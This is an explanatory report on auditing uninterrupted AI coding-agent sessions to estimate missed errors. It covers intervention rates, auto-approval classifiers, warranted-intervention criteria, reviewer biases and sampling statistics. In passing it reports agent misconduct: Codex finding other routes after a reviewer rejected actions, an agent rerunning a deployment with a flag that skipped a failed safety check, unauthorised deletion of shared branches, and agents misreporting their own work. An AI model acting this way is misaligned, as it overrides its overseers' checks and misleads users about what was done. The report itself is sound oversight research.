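# Auditing uninterrupted AI agent sessions to estimate missed errors

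## What it means when nobody interrupts an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system that can take actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. People who give work to agents can usually stop them, but often nobody does. When a session runs uninterrupted, either the agent did nothing that needed stopping or it made an error that nobody noticed. An audit of uninterrupted sessions tries to separate these two cases. Reviewers read a sample of the sessions and judge how many needed a person to step in.

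Most public data on this question come from programming, which adopted agents first. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's public API.

### Turns and sessions

A coding agent reads a file, edits it, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each use of a tool, such as editing a file or running a command, is a tool call. A turn begins when the agent starts work on a person's message and ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask a question, or is interrupted by the person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, while one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

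A session is one run of an agent on a user's request or series of requests, with all its steps recorded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns, each with around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A reviewer therefore has about forty actions to read in a typical session, though a single prompt sometimes triggers more than a hundred. These figures exclude unattended runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

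### How people supervise

An intervention is any human act that stops, refuses, corrects or redirects the agent during a session. An uninterrupted session is one with no interventions.

Under the most cautious arrangement, the agent must ask before it acts. Until August 2026, Claude Code did this by default, showing a prompt for the user to approve or refuse before it ran a command or changed a file. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks before acting outside its sandbox, the area where it may work freely, and the user can approve that action once or approve all actions of that type for the session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon Web Services' agents can also hand control back so that a person can change the details of an action before it runs.

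At the other extreme, the user turns off the prompts and every action goes through, which is called full auto-approval. Many users still watch the agent's output and interrupt when it goes wrong.

Software has recently taken over much of the work of approving agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would send tool calls past a classifier, a model that blocks actions it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. OpenAI has a similar mode for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sample of 10,000 actions inside the company. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have waited for a person. A second agent reviewed those 720 and rejected seven. Codex found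 another route in four of the seven cases, so only three of the 10,000 actions reached a person. Interruptions are rare in such a deployment, so an auditor can learn little from their absence.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's usage study found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Full auto-approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic thinks this is because new users review each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August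 and December 2025.

An interruption rate per turn is easy to mistake for a rate per session. If interruptions were independent across turns, which they surely aren't, a four-turn session would have no interruptions about 81% of the time at the newcomers' rate and 69% at the experienced users' rate.

Interruptions are also only a small part of all interventions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. But after 45.7% of prompts, they pushed back once the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about ten cases of pushback for each interruption recorded. These volunteers are early adopters, and other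 users may well push back less.

Refusals at the permission prompt are even rarer. Users accepted 93% of prompts when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. That contrast may point to reflexive approval, but users can disagree with a plan over taste and priorities, which are rarely at issue in a command to list files. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, so users have no prompts to refuse.

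### The four outcomes

A session has one of four outcomes, depending on whether an intervention was warranted and whether one took place. An intervention is warranted if a competent supervisor should have made it, given what they could have known at the time. This judgement needs its own rules.

| | Intervention warranted | Intervention not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody intervened** | Error caught | Needless intervention |
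| **Nobody intervened** | Error missed | Nothing to catch |

Interruption logs fill only the upper row. For the lower row, they give the total number of sessions that nobody stopped, but not how many of those sessions contained missed errors.

Even the upper row needs interpreting, because people interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, so this group includes both the agent's mistakes and facts that nobody had told it. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, hanging or excessive. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Those last three groups, 19% of the total, have nothing to do with error.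 The rate at which experienced users catch errors must therefore be a good deal lower than their 9% interruption rate.

Developers describe their reasons for interrupting somewhat differently. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 51% because it has changed more than they asked. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. These figures are shares of people, while Anthropic's are shares of interruptions, so both can be right.

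### Same log, different error rates

In a hypothetical example, three teams each run 1,000 sessions. Teams A and B each intervene in 50 sessions, 40 times with good reason and 10 times without. Team A has a reliable agent and an alert supervisor. Team B has a poor agent and a supervisor who checks on it now and then while doing other work. Team C has a reliable agent and nobody watching it.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
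|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an intervention | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Uninterrupted sessions | 950 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Of these, sessions with a missed error | 10 | 190 | 10 |
| Residual error rate | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 83% | 100% |

The logs of A and B are identical, with an intervention in 5% of sessions, so a manager could not tell from them that one team lets through nineteen times as many bad sessions as the other.

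The residual error rate is the share of uninterrupted sessions that contain at least one missed error. Lawyers, who face the same problem when they search large collections of documents, call it elusion. It is the figure to use when deciding how far to rely on work from an uninterrupted session. The miss rate, which measures the supervision, is the share of sessions warranting an intervention that didn't get one. Teams A and C have the same residual error rate, yet A's supervisor catches four bad sessions in five and C's catches none. C's users are safe only while the agent performs well, because nobody would notice if a new model or a harder kind of task made it worse.

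The miss rate is the harder of the two to obtain because someone must also sort the warranted interventions in the upper row from the needless ones. Counting whole sessions hides some missed errors. A user may correct a file name early on and then overlook a deleted database table an hour later. That session goes into the upper row as a caught error, so an audit of only uninterrupted sessions will not include it.

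### Reliable agents and inattentive supervisors

Some published evidence supports the view that people interrupt an agent less because it is reliable. Over the months when interventions by Anthropic's staff fell, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, though Claude judged the success. People may also interrupt less because the agent stops on its own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than the users in their study interrupted it.

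There is at least as much evidence for inattention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve with less scrutiny and used no more safeguards than others. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under deadline pressure, so repeated approval isn't necessarily a sign of growing trust.

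People also have more agent work to watch than they used to. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the vendor blog jellyfishresearch, compares Claude Code turns by length. The human was active for 30% of the time or less in 9% of ordinary turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. The logs cannot distinguish a user who interrupts from one who merely adds context, so the figures indicate whether users were present but give little evidence of how closely they were watching.

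A supervisor who reads only the agent's closing summary learns very little about the run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. A summary referred to about one action in eleven, and someone working from it alone could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Both figures were the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a sparse summary is not evidence that a session went wrong.

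Both explanations can be true at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they would need to take over. On this view, people tend to become worse at supervising an agent when it works well, and a team that starts out like A drifts towards C while its intervention count falls, which everyone takes as a good sign. This is a position paper that draws on older automation research and early studies of AI users, and it does not measure missed errors in agent sessions.

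What happens to an agent's work afterwards is a partial check on whether developers who didn't interrupt it were satisfied. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) opened by GitHub's Copilot agent. In 58% of them, no developer sent the agent any feedback. Maintainers never merged 38% of these, compared with 22% of the pull requests that did receive feedback. Developers had also added their own commits to 38% of the no-feedback pull requests that were merged. Rejection is a crude measure of error, since some developers assign the same issue to Copilot several times to see what it produces. Still, a lack of feedback clearly did not always mean that developers were satisfied with the work.

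Companies nonetheless measure agents by how often people intervene. *Wink* (2026) reports a live A/B test of a system that automatically corrects a coding agent's misbehaviour. Engineers in the group with the system intervened 4.2% less per session, and the paper treats the number of interventions as a direct measure of how much human oversight the agent required. This comparison is better than a before-and-after one, because both groups worked over the same period and there is no obvious reason for one to have started out more watchful. Failed tool calls also fell, from 5.29% to 5.07%, which suggests that the agent improved a little. But a system that corrects visible mistakes also removes the cues that make engineers look closer, which would reduce interventions too. To find out which happened, someone would have to read a sample of the uninterrupted sessions from each group.

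## When an intervention was warranted

Reviewers need a rule for what to count before they can turn a stack of uninterrupted sessions into an error rate. The simplest rule would count every session in which the agent made a mistake. But agents make many small mistakes and fix them a moment later, and some mistakes leave nothing in the log that a supervisor could have noticed. A more useful rule has four conditions, all of which must hold at the same point in the session:

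- the agent did something wrong, or something that nobody had authorised;
- a competent supervisor could have known this at the time;
- stepping in would have helped;
- the harm at stake was worth the interruption.

"Competent" also needs a standard. Hospital researchers need one too when they search patient records for avoidable injuries. A Dutch study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, measured care against the performance expected of "the average practitioner". For agent sessions, the equivalent standard is an ordinary developer following the session, which is a lower bar than the person who wrote the code base.

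### Wrong or unauthorised acts

Reviewers can find many wrong acts by comparing the request with what the agent did and what it reported. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected a coding agent, some of them from the SWE-chat logs. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%. Only 18% involved faulty code, so an audit that just tested the code would miss most of what developers object to.

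Authorisation is harder to judge, and Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code's auto mode follows a fixed procedure for doing so. It first works out what an action would actually do, including the contents of any script the agent writes and then runs. It then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside and skipping checks on shared systems. Next it applies a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Finally, it checks what the user authorised. An action isn't authorised just because it serves the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as authorisation.

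In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer who asks only whether the agent did what the user requested could arguably answer yes, even though the user had not authorised the deletion of those branches on that server.

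When the classifier wrongly lets a dangerous action through, it has usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user authorised the action. For example, it has taken "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history. Human reviewers can easily make the same mistake, so an audit form should require them to quote the words that authorised the action.

It is harder to judge whether an intervention was warranted when the user would not have minded the act. Tang and colleagues discarded 46% of the episodes their model first extracted, and in about 39% of those discarded, the developer had never objected to the agent's alleged error. Requiring an objection suits a study of complaints, but uninterrupted sessions contain no complaints by definition, so an audit that required one would always estimate a residual error rate of zero. Reviewers can instead look at evidence from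 before the act, such as written project instructions or a habit of approving the same command, though Anthropic warns that one earlier approval isn't a pattern. If that evidence suggests the user would not have minded, the act is still unauthorised, but the harm is probably too small to justify an interruption.

### What a supervisor could have known

Reviewers read a session after it has ended, and knowing the outcome changes how the earlier steps look. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff tested this effect on students in Israel. They read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group got only the passage. Four other groups were also told that one of the outcomes had really happened, a different one for each group.

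In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the estimate rose from 34% to 57%. When another class was told to answer as if they did not know the outcome, the difference was still 9.2 points. Believing an outcome had happened also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from their defeats. An auditor who knows that a session ended with a deleted database will likewise give more weight to facts that look like warning signs.

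This effect is well known, but its size is less certain. The replication atlas in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The successful one repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, as an auditor has to.

Telling reviewers to disregard the ending is therefore unlikely to be enough, and hiding the ending is safer. One reviewer could read the whole session and mark the points where something may have gone wrong. A second would then read the log up to one of those points and say whether they would have stepped in. Some logs should be cut at harmless points, since otherwise the second reviewer could infer from the cut that something may have gone wrong there.

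Datasets of agent failures rarely take this precaution. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected failed runs of agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Annotators marked the "critical step" in each run, meaning the earliest decision that established the failure and that, if corrected, would have kept a right answer within reach. They worked only from the recorded run, without browsing, and were instructed not to blame a search merely because it was unhelpful. Both rules guard against hindsight. But the annotators knew that the run had failed, and were instructed to trace the wrong answer backwards before reading forwards. Fischhoff suspected that such backward reasoning contributes to hindsight bias, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turnings. The critical steps show where failures began, but a supervisor may have had no way to recognise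 them at the time.

### Errors that the log doesn't show

Sometimes the result is wrong but the log contains no sign of it. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, an agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer then hit a database error on first using the feature. If the developer hadn't come back to the chat, the log would have ended with the confirmation. The wrong result counts as a missed error if the agent never ran the feature, because a supervisor could have noticed the missing test. It doesn't count if the agent ran reasonable tests and they passed, because a supervisor would have had nothing to notice.

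SearchAuditor has explicit rules for cases that its annotators could not settle. The pool began with 1,674 failed runs, and the annotators discarded 431 of them, about a quarter, for one of five reasons. Discarding is reasonable when the aim is a clean benchmark. An audit that estimates a rate has to put each case somewhere:

| Reason for discarding the run | Treatment in an audit |
|---|---|
| The answer was right and differed from the reference only in form, such as rounding | No error |
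| The question was ambiguous or the reference answer out of date | No error, unless the agent should have asked |
| The log was corrupt or incomplete | Undecided |
| The decisive evidence never reached the log because of the environment, such as a search engine that returned nothing | Undecided, unless the agent presented a guess as a finding |
| Several equally serious errors, with no single origin | Error |

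Reviewers should report the undecided sessions separately. Suppose they read 200 sessions, find missed errors in 10 and cannot decide on 20. The error rate in the sample is then between 5% and 15%. Dropping the undecided sessions would give 5.6%, which is right only if they contain errors as often as the others. They may well contain errors more often, because a session that went wrong is more likely to have ended early.

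### Whether stepping in would have helped

Agents often repair their own errors, as when the shell rejects a mistyped command and the agent's next command is correct. Tang and colleagues labelled 20% of malformed commands and tool calls as self-corrected, but the true share is surely higher because they studied only episodes that drew a complaint. Counting self-corrected errors as missed would inflate the rate, since no sensible supervisor would interrupt the agent for them.

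Excusing an error because the agent later repaired it also relies on hindsight, since the supervisor could not have known the repair would come. A better test is whether waiting was reasonable. If the error was reversible and the agent's next check was likely to expose it, the supervisor could wait, whether or not the repair came. If no repair came, intervention became warranted later, when the agent built further work on the error or declared the task finished. If the error had an immediate outside effect, such as an email to the wrong customer, intervention was warranted even if the agent later apologised.

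Intervening may also fail to rescue the task. Liang and colleagues resumed 213 failed runs of the Kimi K2.6 model from the step where an automated auditor placed the error. With specific advice on how to proceed, 17% of the runs reached the right answer. With only a generic prompt to reconsider, 6% did, compared with 9% when the agent started again. A supervisor who suspects an error but cannot identify it may therefore do better to restart the agent than to prompt it to reconsider. Stopping the agent can still be worthwhile when the task cannot be rescued, because it saves work. In the full dataset of failed runs, agents made 45% of their tool calls after the critical error.

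### Weighing the harm without the outcome

An intervention is warranted when *p* × *r* × *H* > *c*. Here *p* is the probability, given what the supervisor could know, that the agent's step is wrong or unwanted. *H* is the harm if the step stands, *r* is the share of that harm that intervening would avert, and *c* is the burden of the interruption.

In the branch example, suppose that restoring the wrongly deleted branches would take colleagues five hours, and that asking first would take two minutes and prevent all of that work. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a misunderstanding is above 1 in 150. If the user can undo an edit in one minute, a two-minute interruption is never worthwhile, however likely the edit is to be wrong. Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it lets edits inside the project folder through without a classifier check, because version control keeps them reviewable.

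The inequality has no term for the outcome. People find it hard to ignore outcomes in practice, as Baron and Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. They asked 20 students to rate decisions in 15 short medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs, the average rating was 0.70 points higher after a success.

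This bias is separate from the one Fischhoff studied, because the students knew the odds and could not have misremembered them. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure.

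Outcome bias can lead reviewers to overlook missed errors or to record ones that did not occur. In one incident on Anthropic's list, an agent's deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. Reviewers will be inclined to pass such a deployment if it goes smoothly, but it is a missed error from the moment the agent adds the flag. Conversely, an agent may run a project's own test suite, as instructed, and a misconfigured test may wipe a shared folder. A supervisor had no reason to step in, so the session contains no missed error despite the damage.

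### Graded judgements in hospitals

Hospital reviewers usually rate how avoidable an injury was on a scale instead of answering yes or no. A common six-point scale, quoted in the reporting guidance *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, runs from virtually no evidence of preventability to virtually certain evidence. The two middle points are for close calls, one just below even odds and one just above. In the Belgian protocol *Design of a medical record review study*, a clinical team first agrees on whether an adverse event occurred, then scores how likely it is that care caused it, and finally rates preventability and harm. A causation score of 4 or more means that care more likely than not caused the event.

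An agent audit can use the same six-point scale to rate how strong the evidence is that a competent supervisor would have stepped in. Reviewers then don't have to force doubtful cases into a yes or no, and readers can see how much the error rate depends on close calls. The audit still needs to publish its cut-off score. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a systematic review, found that some studies counted an injury as caused by care from a score of 2 and others from a score of 4, so the studies used the same words for different things.

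In the hospital procedure, reviewers know that the patient came to harm before they judge whether anyone could have prevented it, which makes both biases more likely. Agent audits can avoid this problem because an agent's log divides into steps, so an auditor can withhold the later ones from reviewers.

### Severity grades

Whether the harm was worth an interruption depends on where the audit draws the line, and the line makes an enormous difference. Tang and colleagues graded their episodes by damage:

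| Grade | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| No damage | 0.08% |
| Cost in effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage to the system, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to the system, hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not observable | 0.91% |

If every episode counts, there are 16,118 errors. If only damage to the system counts, there are 1,372, and if only damage that is hard to reverse counts, there are 11. Developers noticed all of these errors, and missed errors may have a different mix of severities. But a team that chose its threshold after reading the sessions could cut its agent's error count nearly twelvefold without changing any judgement about what happened. Reviewers may also shift the threshold unintentionally. After many trivial errors, they may stop counting cases that they would have counted on the first day. Fixing the grades beforehand, with written examples on both sides of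 each boundary, prevents a team from choosing its threshold late and limits the drift in reviewers' judgements. The examples matter most at the boundary between lost effort and easily reversed damage. When Tang and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second AI model, this was one of the main places where the two models disagreed.

Hospital harm grades also need adapting. The categories in *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool (PAED-TT-GER)*, for instance, begin with temporary harm that required treatment, so they grade only injuries that occurred. An agent audit should grade the harm that was reasonably likely at the time, so that it also covers reckless deployments that happened to succeed.

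### Counting by action, by turn or by session

The same errors give very different rates per session, per turn and per action. Suppose reviewers read 100 typical sessions of four turns and forty actions each. They find six missed errors, each in a different turn and three of them in one session.

| Unit | Units with a missed error | Total units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 6 | 4,000 | 0.15% |
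| Turn | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |
| Session | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Anthropic reports its classifier's errors as rates per action. Even when these rates are small, a long session can have a substantial chance of containing a missed error, and a user who relies on the finished work is exposed to errors in all the actions behind it. If each action independently had a 0.1% chance of a missed error, about 4% of forty-action sessions and 33% of four-hundred-action sessions would contain at least one. In reality errors cluster, so fewer sessions would be affected at the same rate per action.

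The definition of an action also varies. Auto mode treats a chain of linked commands as one action. Liang and colleagues distinguish tool calls from the separate searches and page visits inside them. Kimi K2.6 averaged 28 calls per failed run but almost 80 searches and page visits, so counting these instead of calls would lower its error rate per action by nearly two thirds. Reviewers also cannot always say which action was at fault. For each error, SearchAuditor's annotators marked a range of equally defensible positions, which averaged four messages.

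Turns are easier to count, but measuring episodes per turn favours agents that people use in long conversations. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per user turn in code editors and 0.051 in terminals, so the editor rate was 2.6 times as high. But terminal sessions have more turns. The study's totals imply about 0.85 episodes per session in editors and 0.68 in terminals, which makes the editor rate only about 25% higher.

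The residual error rate counts whole sessions, and longer sessions have more chances to go wrong. A team that gives its agent bigger tasks will therefore look worse even if the agent makes errors no more often per step. Reviewers can correct for this later if they note the turn, approximate step and severity grade of each missed error as they read. They should record an error once, where it began, and leave out later steps that repeat it.

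## What a random sample of sessions can show

Reading every uninterrupted session is rarely practical, so reviewers read some of them and draw conclusions about the rest. Factories have inspected parts this way for about a century, but engineers designed the factory method to decide whether a batch should ship, while auditors of agents usually need to estimate how many sessions went wrong.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

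Acceptance sampling is a way to decide whether a batch of products is good enough to use. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, developed it for the Bell telephone companies. An inspector draws a random sample from the batch and counts the defective pieces. The batch passes if the count is no higher than a fixed allowance. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece and replaces the defective ones.

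Any such plan carries two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance that a batch at the limit of what the buyer will tolerate passes anyway. The producer's risk is the chance that a batch of the usual quality fails. The pair's later *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) has a worked example with batches of 1,000 pieces. The buyer tolerates 3% defective pieces and accepts a consumer's risk of 10%, and the factory's usual rate is 0.45%. Many plans satisfy this buyer, including these four:

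| Pieces sampled | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average pieces inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |

A plan that allows no defects needs the smallest sample, but more than a quarter of ordinary batches then fail and need a full inspection. The plan that samples 170 pieces requires the least inspection overall. A team with 1,000 uninterrupted sessions could use the same plan by reading 170 of them, passing the batch if at most two contain a missed error, and otherwise reading the other 830.

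An operating characteristic curve gives the chance that a batch passes a particular plan at each possible error rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, calculates the curve for a sample of 52 with three defects allowed:

| Share of the batch that is defective | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
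| 5% | 73.9% |
| 7% | 50.2% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

A steeper curve separates good batches from bad ones more sharply, and it takes a larger sample to get one.

### Why a pass is not an estimate

A batch that passes the NIST plan could have an error rate of 1% or 7%. A pass also doesn't show how many defects the inspector found. Samples with no defects and with three defects both pass, but no defects fits any error rate up to about 7%, while three fits anything from about 1% to 16%. Dodge and Romig say they use the number of defects in a sample to choose what to do next, not to estimate the quality of the batch. They calculate a factory's usual defect rate separately, from the records of at least 25 earlier batches.

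Modern factories mostly take their sampling plans from *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the latest edition of ISO 2859-1, which descends from American military tables. ISO also recommends the plans for maintenance records and administrative procedures, which resemble agent sessions more than machine parts do. Users choose an acceptance quality limit, the highest average share of defective items they would accept, and look up a plan for their batch size.

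Passing at that limit doesn't guarantee an error rate below it. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a limit of 1.5%, in which the inspector checks 125 items and allows up to five defects. A batch with 1.5% defective items passes about 99% of the time, but a batch with 5% still passes about 40% of the time. A team that says its sessions "passed at 1.5%" therefore hasn't shown that its error rate is below 1.5%, or even below 5%. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-105E*, the ancestor of the ISO standard, also states that the limit alone does not give the chance of accepting an individual batch.

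These schemes get much of their protection from rules applied across a series of batches. Under the military standard, inspectors move to a tightened plan when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return to the normal plan after five consecutive passes. In the textbook example, the tightened plan allows three defects instead of five, which cuts the chance of passing a batch with 5% defective items from 40% to 12%. A team could audit its agent this way, and that may be enough for routine monitoring. But ISO intends its scheme for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and requires a separate series for each process. A team that replaces the model behind its agent, or changes how the agent gets approval, has arguably started a new process.

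A team can also estimate an error rate from the same sample. ISO describes its accept-or-reject decision as implicitly based on such an estimate. To make the estimate, the team has to report the error count and the sample size, and calculate which error rates are consistent with those numbers.

### From a count to an error rate

Suppose the residual error rate is p and reviewers read n uninterrupted sessions chosen at random. The binomial formula gives the probability that exactly k of them contain a missed error:

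P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions out of n. If the true rate is 3% and reviewers read 400 sessions, they should find 12 bad ones on average, but they will find exactly 12 only about 12% of the time.

In a real audit, reviewers know the count and use the binomial formula to estimate p. Suppose they found 12 errors in 400 sessions. The best single estimate of p is 12/400, or 3%. The lower end of a 95% interval is 1.56%, the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 *or more* errors. The upper end is 5.18%, the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding 12 *or fewer*. Statisticians call this an exact interval because it comes directly from the binomial formula. If many teams ran audits like this one, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

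A common spreadsheet shortcut takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. For 12 in 400 it gives 1.3% to 4.7%, which is too low at both ends because the probabilities are lopsided when errors are rare. If the sample has no errors, the interval runs from zero to zero. The Wilson interval, which *ASSERT* (2026) uses in its pipeline for auditing generative AI systems, avoids both problems. For 12 in 400 it gives 1.7% to 5.2%, so the choice between Wilson and exact intervals hardly matters here.

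### When reviewers find no errors

A sample with no errors shows that the error rate is probably low, and the binomial formula gives a limit on how high it could still be. If each session has a probability p of containing a missed error, the probability that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

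The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the equation simplifies to np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without complications, but only for samples of more than 30.

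| Sessions read, none with an error | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The last column is higher because it uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, as does a statistics note from the University of York. That keeps the zero-error case consistent with the two-sided intervals for other counts. Either convention is fine, but a team comparing two audits should use the same one for both.

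Tests of agents often rely on few runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of agents on office tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract. On most of the tasks with eight runs, the agents did no damage, but the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate on such a task still extends to 36.9%. With 16 clean runs, it extends to 20.6%. Agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs (12.5%) of one task, a change request. At that rate, an agent would get through eight runs without doing damage about a third of the time, so some of the apparently safe tasks may be no safer than that one.

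The same equation gives the number of sessions a team must read to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one error. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether the people responsible for AI-written research understand it. If a quarter of such audits would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Rarer events require larger samples. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, calculates that 90 runs without an occurrence are needed to conclude with 99% confidence that an event's rate is below 5%. For a rate below 1%, the number is 459. Finding one error is a good reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence of how common errors are.

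An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. A team that finds no errors in 300 sessions and budgets for repairs at the upper limit of 1% will almost certainly budget too much. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises this habit and recommends a Bayesian method that combines the new sample with existing knowledge. Suppose an earlier audit of the same agent found two errors in 200 sessions. Pooling the two audits gives two in 500, or 0.4%, which is a more useful figure for the budget than either 0% or 1%. The method depends on how well the earlier evidence fits the current agent, so if the agent's model has changed since the first audit, the old errors may be a poor guide to the new rate.

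### The number read and the percentage read

Audit policies often specify a percentage, such as 5% of all sessions. For a team with 200 uninterrupted sessions, that means reading 10. For a team with 100,000, it means reading 5,000. The two teams follow the same policy and learn very different amounts:

| Uninterrupted sessions | Sessions read | Percentage read | Upper limit if none has an error |
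|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.03% | 1% |

If the true rate is 3%, the small team has a 74% chance of finding nothing in its 10 sessions. If it finds one error, its estimate is 10%, with an interval from 0.3% to 45%. The large team will find about 150 errors and get an interval of 2.5% to 3.5%.

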